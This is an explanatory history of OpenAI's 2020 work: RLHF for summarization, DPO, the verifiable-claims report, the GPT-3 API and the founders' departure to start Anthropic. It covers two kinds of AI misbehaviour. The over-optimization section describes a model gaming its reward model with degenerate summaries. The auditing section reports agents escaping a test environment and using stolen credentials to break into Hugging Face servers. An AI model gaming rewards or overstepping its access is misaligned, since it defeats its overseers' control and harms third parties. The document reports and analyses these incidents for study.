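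The last step was reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary of a post, receives a single score at the end, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. It did this a million times, using a standard algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The score was not simply the reward model's output:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from that supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. If the model being trained is 22,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write a certain summary, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is 0.5, which would cancel A's lead over B in the example above.

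The average of that logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It was 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, so a typical summary was about a million times as likely as before. Over a summary of 40 to 48 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

### Results on Reddit posts and news

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model with 12 billion parameters, the figure was 43%. OpenAI's main result that year had been that bigger models do better, but here changing the training objective helped more than making the model about nine times larger. Size still helped, and a feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 70%.

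Length explained part of this preference. Labelers liked longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit. The team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from the relative length of the two summaries and from which system had written them. When they set the length difference to zero, the preference rate fell from 70% to 65%. On a seven-point scale, the feedback model improved on the supervised one most in coverage, or how much of the important information the summary contained.

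The reward model's scores also reflected more than length. When labelers made small improvements to summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The model almost always gave a summary a lower score after someone swapped the roles of the people in it. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model favored the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and only 50% on the feedback model's, which is no better than chance.

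Stiennon and colleagues then gave the models news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* without training them on any news summaries. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
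| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model clearly beat the supervised model that had seen the same Reddit posts, so it had learned something about summarizing in general. The post also said that, after controlling for length, it beat the human-written summaries, though the paper says only "nearly as good." The post's claim is shaky. The feedback model's ratings rose by 0.87 points per 100 extra characters, so extrapolating to 314 characters puts it well ahead, but its summaries hardly ever came near that length. Adjusting the human summaries to 175 characters instead, using their own much flatter trend, gives them a rating of about 5.35, still slightly above the model's.

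The human summaries were also easy to beat. They were the bullet-point highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the human summary. In 13 of them the summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

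### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is trained on only certain kinds of summaries. To find out how far they could optimize against it, Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of the reward model to train a series of models with weaker and weaker drift penalties, and had labelers judge the results. At first the summaries got better. Then the models began to over-optimize, meaning that people's ratings fell while the predicted ratings kept rising. Eventually a higher score from the reward model meant a worse summary.

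OpenAI's post illustrates over-optimization with a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man asking whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with an obscene demand to change a "policy" that the man never mentioned. The model's other summaries follow the same template, including those of posts about a broken fridge and a jealous girlfriend. They keep the rough gist of each post, but no labeler would choose them. The reward model scored them highly because the comparisons it learned from included nothing like them.

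This model had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. The penalty kept the final models in the range where the reward model's scores still reflected summary quality, but it didn't correct the reward model's flaws. ROUGE has a worse version of the same problem. When the team generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward models.

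### Limits and objections

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, on top of thousands of hours of labelers' time. The model's summaries still weren't reliably good. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of its Reddit summaries, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

A more serious gap is that OpenAI didn't pay the same labelers to write excellent summaries and train a model to imitate those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that this would have been the fair test, but said it was too expensive. Without it, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning from comparisons and how much came from having better data than Reddit users' own summaries.

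The evaluation adds to this problem because the people who judged the final models seem to have come from the same pool as those who supplied the training comparisons. A model trained on these people's preferences should please them more than a model trained on Reddit summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in 2019. The labelers again agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on the final Reddit evaluations, which is some evidence that their judgments weren't unusual, though the researchers had also taught them what to look for.

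Critics at the time also pointed out that the method joins two nearly unrelated ideas. The first is to collect preferences and train a model to predict them. The second is to use reinforcement learning to raise a score given to a whole text, which would work the same way if the score had nothing to do with people. The paper shows that the combination works but not how much each part contributed, and the second part takes more resources and is less reliable. *GPT 2 preference learning*, a page by the independent writer Gwern, describes an attempt to use the 2019 method. He found the reinforcement learning unstable, but later attributed much of his trouble to a reward model too small to learn his taste.

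The critics suggested asking people about individual tokens. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a labeler could mark "Canada" as wrong, and the model could learn to make that word less likely. A single score for the whole text doesn't show where the error is, so reinforcement learning has to locate it. One reply was that something must still turn the marks into changes in probability, and that the result would resemble reinforcement learning with a reward after every token. Marking tokens is also hard to apply to coverage, where the feedback model gained most, because a summary that leaves out the main point has no wrong token to mark.

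The paper contains some evidence on whether reinforcement learning was needed. The team also had the supervised model write many summaries and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers found these about as good as summaries from reinforcement learning with the same average reward. This supports the critics' suspicion that most of the improvement came from the reward model. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that it produces a model that writes such a summary on the first attempt, while the alternative may have to write hundreds for every post.

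The NeurIPS reviewers of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), as the conference version is titled, came to a similar view. They found almost nothing new in the technique and wanted more comparisons with other summarization systems, but the strong results and large dataset persuaded them. One raised a score from 2 to 6 after reading the team's reply.

The experiment doesn't settle whose preferences a model should learn. OpenAI wrote that the method can train a model towards a given idea of good behavior but can't supply that idea. The researchers' judgment was a reasonable standard for summaries. For subjects on which people disagree, OpenAI recommended involving the groups the technology would affect and hiring labelers from them. Of the 21 labelers who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

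### What followed

In 2022 OpenAI used the same steps to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors wrote the demonstrations, which covered a much wider range of tasks. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 and Google's Gemini among later models that used human feedback.

Huang and colleagues were the first to openly reproduce how the 2020 results improve with model size. They trained models of about 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's data, with four random seeds each, and the two larger ones beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so this is only indirect evidence about what people prefer. The paper also documents more than 20 details that can determine whether training succeeds. For example, if the token that marks the end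 of a text is also used as padding, the model may never learn to stop writing.

The critics' wish to train on preferences without reinforcement learning also came true, in a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO. It rests on a piece of algebra. The reinforcement-learning step has an exact best solution, in which the probability of a summary is proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

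r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two summaries of the same post, so the last term cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss leaves a formula that contains only the language model and its starting point:

loss = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_preferred|x) / π₀(y_preferred|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x) / π₀(y_rejected|x)])]

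Developers can minimize this directly on the comparisons, without using a separate reward model or generating text during training. Huang and colleagues name Zephyr 7B, Tulu 70B and Mixtral 8x7B among the models trained this way. DPO addresses the complaint about reinforcement learning, but the one about individual tokens still applies because DPO also learns from judgments of whole texts.

Other researchers collected more detailed feedback than a choice between two texts. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts from OpenAI's dataset. InstructGPT generated 20 revisions of each summary based on the comments, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on selected revisions.

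In 2022 researchers at OpenAI studied over-optimization in its own right. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model to measure the effect without paying for every judgment. They then trained other reward models to imitate the gold one and optimized against the imitations. Training with a drift penalty scored about as well on the gold model as training without one and stopping early, even though the two procedures produced different models. This suggests that the penalty is a less special safeguard than it seemed in the 2020 experiment.

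Practitioners still track the drift. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a very large KL divergence during training usually means a bug or a broken model. The lecture's example is a run that used automatic answer checking for the reward instead of human preferences, so one half of OpenAI's method can be used without the other. Research on the preference half has also continued. The *‘preference learning’ directory* on Gwern's site lists 2025 work on better exploration in RLHF, alongside papers on possible faults of chatbots: *Machine Bullshit* (2025), about models' disregard for truth, and a 2026 study of delusional spirals in chat logs.

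OpenAI's post ended with a problem that better optimization cannot solve. Labelers who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will reward whatever looks right. Anyone can compare two summaries of a short Reddit post, but some answers would take a person a great deal of research to check. OpenAI proposed giving people tools to help them evaluate answers, including AI tools that could also improve through human feedback. In 2021 it tried a related approach on whole books. A model summarized short passages and then summarized the summaries, so a person could check each step without reading the book. Its summary of *Frankenstein* followed most of the plot but wrongly identified Mary Shelley, the novel's author, as the character who rescues a stranger from a drifting sledge.

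## The verifiable-claims report, the API launch and the departures

OpenAI's summarization team worried about answers that people can't check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), a policy report, had raised a similar worry that when an AI company says its system is safe, outsiders usually can't find out whether that is true. The report proposed ways to change this. Its 59 authors came from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google, Intel, universities and think tanks, and not all the authors endorsed every part.

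### The case for verifiable claims

By 2020 many companies had adopted ethics principles for AI. Brundage and colleagues thought these were useful but only a first step. Principles are not binding, and it is often unclear what they require a company to do. Two groups can agree on "fairness" and mean different things by it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company is following its principles, which invites accusations of "ethics washing". The report compares this with air travel, where people trust aircraft makers because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety rather than publicity campaigns.

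The report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. A company's statement that it deletes users' text within 30 days meets this definition, because an auditor could look for older text, but a promise to respect privacy doesn't. The standard is looser than that of formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof. Brundage and colleagues also expected verifiable claims to ease competitive pressure, since a developer that can confirm its rivals are being careful has less reason to cut corners.

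They made ten recommendations:

| Area | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Outside auditing | A coalition should create a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers should look for risks by attacking or misusing their own systems, and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try rewarding people who report flaws |
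| Institutions | Incident sharing | Developers should share more information about AI incidents, including through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should develop record-keeping requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how AI systems work inside, with a focus on assessing risk |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use tools that protect the data models learn from |
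| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should add security features to AI chips or agree on how to use existing ones |
| Hardware | Compute measurement | At least one laboratory should measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail |
| Hardware | Academic computing | Governments should fund much more computing power for academics, so they can check industry's claims |

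The ten recommendations are modest. The first is to study auditing rather than to carry out audits, and none of them is binding, which is the same criticism Brundage and colleagues made of ethics principles. They acknowledged that verification alone would not be enough, because some important claims can't be verified and governments still have to give developers the right incentives.

OpenAI moved towards the recommendation on compute a month after the report, when the GPT-3 paper listed the training compute of all eight models. It moved away from the recommendation in 2023, when it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training compute.

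### Auditing and incident sharing in 2026

Outside evaluation of AI models is much more common than it was in 2020, but evaluators still depend on developers for access. A recent case involves both auditing and incident sharing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, co-wrote the 2020 report while working at OpenAI.

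In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers urged OpenAI to keep a promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its safety commitment. OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. Whoever is right, an audit is less useful if employees are unsure what they may tell the auditor.

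The final version of California's SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, though large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Dario Amodei described it as a transparency law that makes companies show which safety and security tests they have run. He said it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and so applies to only four or five companies.

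Incident sharing has progressed further. In November 2020, the Partnership on AI, one of the institutions behind the report, opened a public database of AI incidents built largely from news coverage. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required developers of the most compute-intensive models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. But these reports go to governments, while Brundage and colleagues also wanted developers to learn from each other's failures.

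### Microscope

In the same week, OpenAI published Microscope, a small example of the interpretability research recommended in the report. It is a collection of images showing what the neurons in eight image-recognition networks respond to. A neuron is a single unit of the network, which becomes more or less active depending on the picture. To make each image, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron more active. The result might look like fur, a curve or a dog's snout.

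Researchers had been making such images for years, one neuron at a time. A shared collection allowed verifiable claims on a very small scale. Someone who claimed that a certain neuron detects curves could point to it, and others could look for themselves. The images are limited evidence, though, because they show what activates a neuron most and can miss other things it responds to. Microscope also covered only vision models, not language models like the one OpenAI was about to start selling.

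### The API

OpenAI announced its API, its first commercial product, on 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI (2020) described the API as a "text in, text out" interface. A customer's software sent a prompt to OpenAI's servers and received a GPT-3 model's continuation of the text. Customers could put a few examples in the prompt or have a model trained further on their own data or on human feedback. They never received the model's weights, the parameter values they would have needed to run it themselves.

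The API began as a private beta, for which people had to request access. Early users included Reddit, the study site Quizlet, the search company Algolia and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. In its launch post, OpenAI said it would cut off obviously harmful uses such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

OpenAI updated the page on 18 September without marking the changes, so some of the more detailed rules may have been added after the launch. They appear in a list of questions and answers that also mentions early results from academic partners and tens of thousands of applicants for research access, which suggests that OpenAI revised at least part of the list after June. The rules required OpenAI to review every application before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how risky it was and how open-ended it was. OpenAI was most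 concerned about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, limiting its length or restricting the topics.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights:

1. Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, while an API would also serve small ones.
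3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access, which is impossible once a model is public.

### How well the safety argument holds up

Critics thought safety was also a convenient reason to keep a valuable product in-house. OpenAI had been open about the business motive, listing revenue first among its three reasons. The important question is whether the other two would have justified the decision on their own.

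The second reason is true but doesn't support withholding the weights. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so loading it would have required at least 11 of the largest V100 chips. Few small companies could have managed that. But OpenAI could have both offered the API and published the weights. The argument also doesn't apply to the smaller GPT-3 models, some of which would have run on a single chip, and OpenAI kept those private too.

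The third reason is much better. With GPT-2, OpenAI could delay the release and watch for misuse, but it could not take the full model back after publishing it in November 2019. With the API, it could start with a few customers and change the rules as it learned. But this protection could last only until someone else published a comparable model. In July 2022, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that anyone could download.

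It also relied on OpenAI to run its access system well, and Amodei reportedly had doubts about that. According to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in *The Atlantic*, Amodei asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a list of approved GPT-3 beta customers. Altman sent one, but Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned.

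In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could access the underlying model and build it into its products. Elon Musk wrote that this seemed like "the opposite of open." The license is consistent with the safety argument, since one known partner is easier to supervise than the general public. But it also shows that keeping the weights private had commercial value, because OpenAI could not have sold exclusive rights to a model that anyone could download.

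### What OpenAI learned about misuse

The best evidence for the third reason is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), whose first author, Miles Brundage, had also led the verifiable-claims report. OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware. It also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

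OpenAI had limited the length of the API's output as a safeguard because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study later found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

OpenAI also admitted some mistakes. It had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It had also been slow to act on some misuse because it lacked a clear policy. Existing academic tests often didn't reflect the problems OpenAI saw in practice, so it was building its own.

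All of this supports the case for gradual release. OpenAI learned that it had been worrying about the wrong things only because it could see how people used the model, and it could then change its rules. It would have had far less information about a model running on other people's computers. But OpenAI gave no figures for either approach when it said its own had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Without them, its claim falls short of the standard Brundage and colleagues set in 2020, because outsiders had little evidence to test it with. Since 2024 OpenAI has published regular reports on malicious accounts it has banned, but these describe selected cases and don't show how much misuse it misses.

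According to the post, OpenAI was also pleasantly surprised that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, the successor to the summarization experiment, to the original GPT-3. OpenAI had developed InstructGPT as research on long-term alignment. The company warned that safety and usefulness would not always go together so well.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Because it would not be able to withdraw them, it first tried to measure the damage they could do. It trained a version of the larger model on biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. So OpenAI no longer treats being able to cut off access as essential for every model, though its most capable ones are still available only through its own services and those of its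 partners.

### The departures

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research." Mira Murati, who had helped lead the API's launch, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, with safety as a key part of her role. OpenAI said it wanted to integrate research, products and safety more closely. Murati later became chief technology officer and left in 2024.

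The new project was Anthropic. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded it in 2021 with five others. The five were Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah, and Benjamin Mann also often appears as a co-founder. Together they had led much of the work that made OpenAI's year:

| Person | Work at OpenAI in 2020 | What they did next |
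|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Scaling laws, GPT-3, summarization | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Scaling laws, *AI and Efficiency*, GPT-3 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling laws, GPT-3 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws, GPT-3 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | GPT-3, verifiable claims | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Microscope | Co-founded Anthropic |
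| Benjamin Mann | GPT-3 | Joined Anthropic at its start |
| Tom Henighan | Scaling laws, GPT-3 | Joined Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | GPT-3, verifiable claims | Joined Anthropic |
| Danny Hernandez | *AI and Efficiency* | Joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Summarization | Founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Daniel Ziegler | GPT-3, summarization | Joined Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit |

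Christiano announced in January 2021 that he had left. METR began as a project at his new center, so Christiano and Barnes, who had both contributed to OpenAI's 2020 papers, helped create the organization that OpenAI brought in six years later. Safety research at OpenAI continued after these departures. Jan Leike arrived in early 2021 to lead its alignment team and stayed until 2024, when he too went to Anthropic.

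### Competing accounts of the split

OpenAI's announcement makes the parting sound friendly, but Amodei's later accounts are much harsher. The announcement quotes him thanking Altman and telling coworkers that "we share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence."

In the February 2026 interview, with the investor Nikhil Kamath, Amodei said he and his co-founders had held two convictions. The first, which they had persuaded OpenAI's leaders to share, was that scaling up models would bring enormous gains. The second was that such powerful technology had to be developed in the right way. There was much talk about this at OpenAI, but he was not convinced that the company was serious. In June, he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave. He said dishonesty made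 it hard to stay, as did the feeling that he couldn't trust people whose values were not what they claimed.

A *Wall Street Journal* account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, also describes quarrels over power and credit. It relies on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project and felt that Altman played down Amodei's contributions. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of each other, which started another fight. When Altman went to Amodei's house late that year to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would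 need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

One dispute was about principle from the start. Roose and the *Journal* both describe a 2017 idea to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to governments, which appalled Amodei. In Roose's version, as 龙 summarizes it, the plan was to auction it among major powers. An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country.

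No one in this dispute is neutral. OpenAI had good reason to make its research chief's departure look amicable, and Amodei now runs its main rival, which presents itself as the safer choice. Still, both the *Journal* and Roose describe his distrust of Altman and Brockman, which is hard to separate from his concerns about safety. Reporting directly to the board would have given him both more power and more say over how OpenAI handled the risks.

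The prediction that the new project would focus less on products was right only for a while. The *Journal* reports that in his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. By 2026 he was telling Chang that Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled in a single quarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admitted Anthropic also struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.
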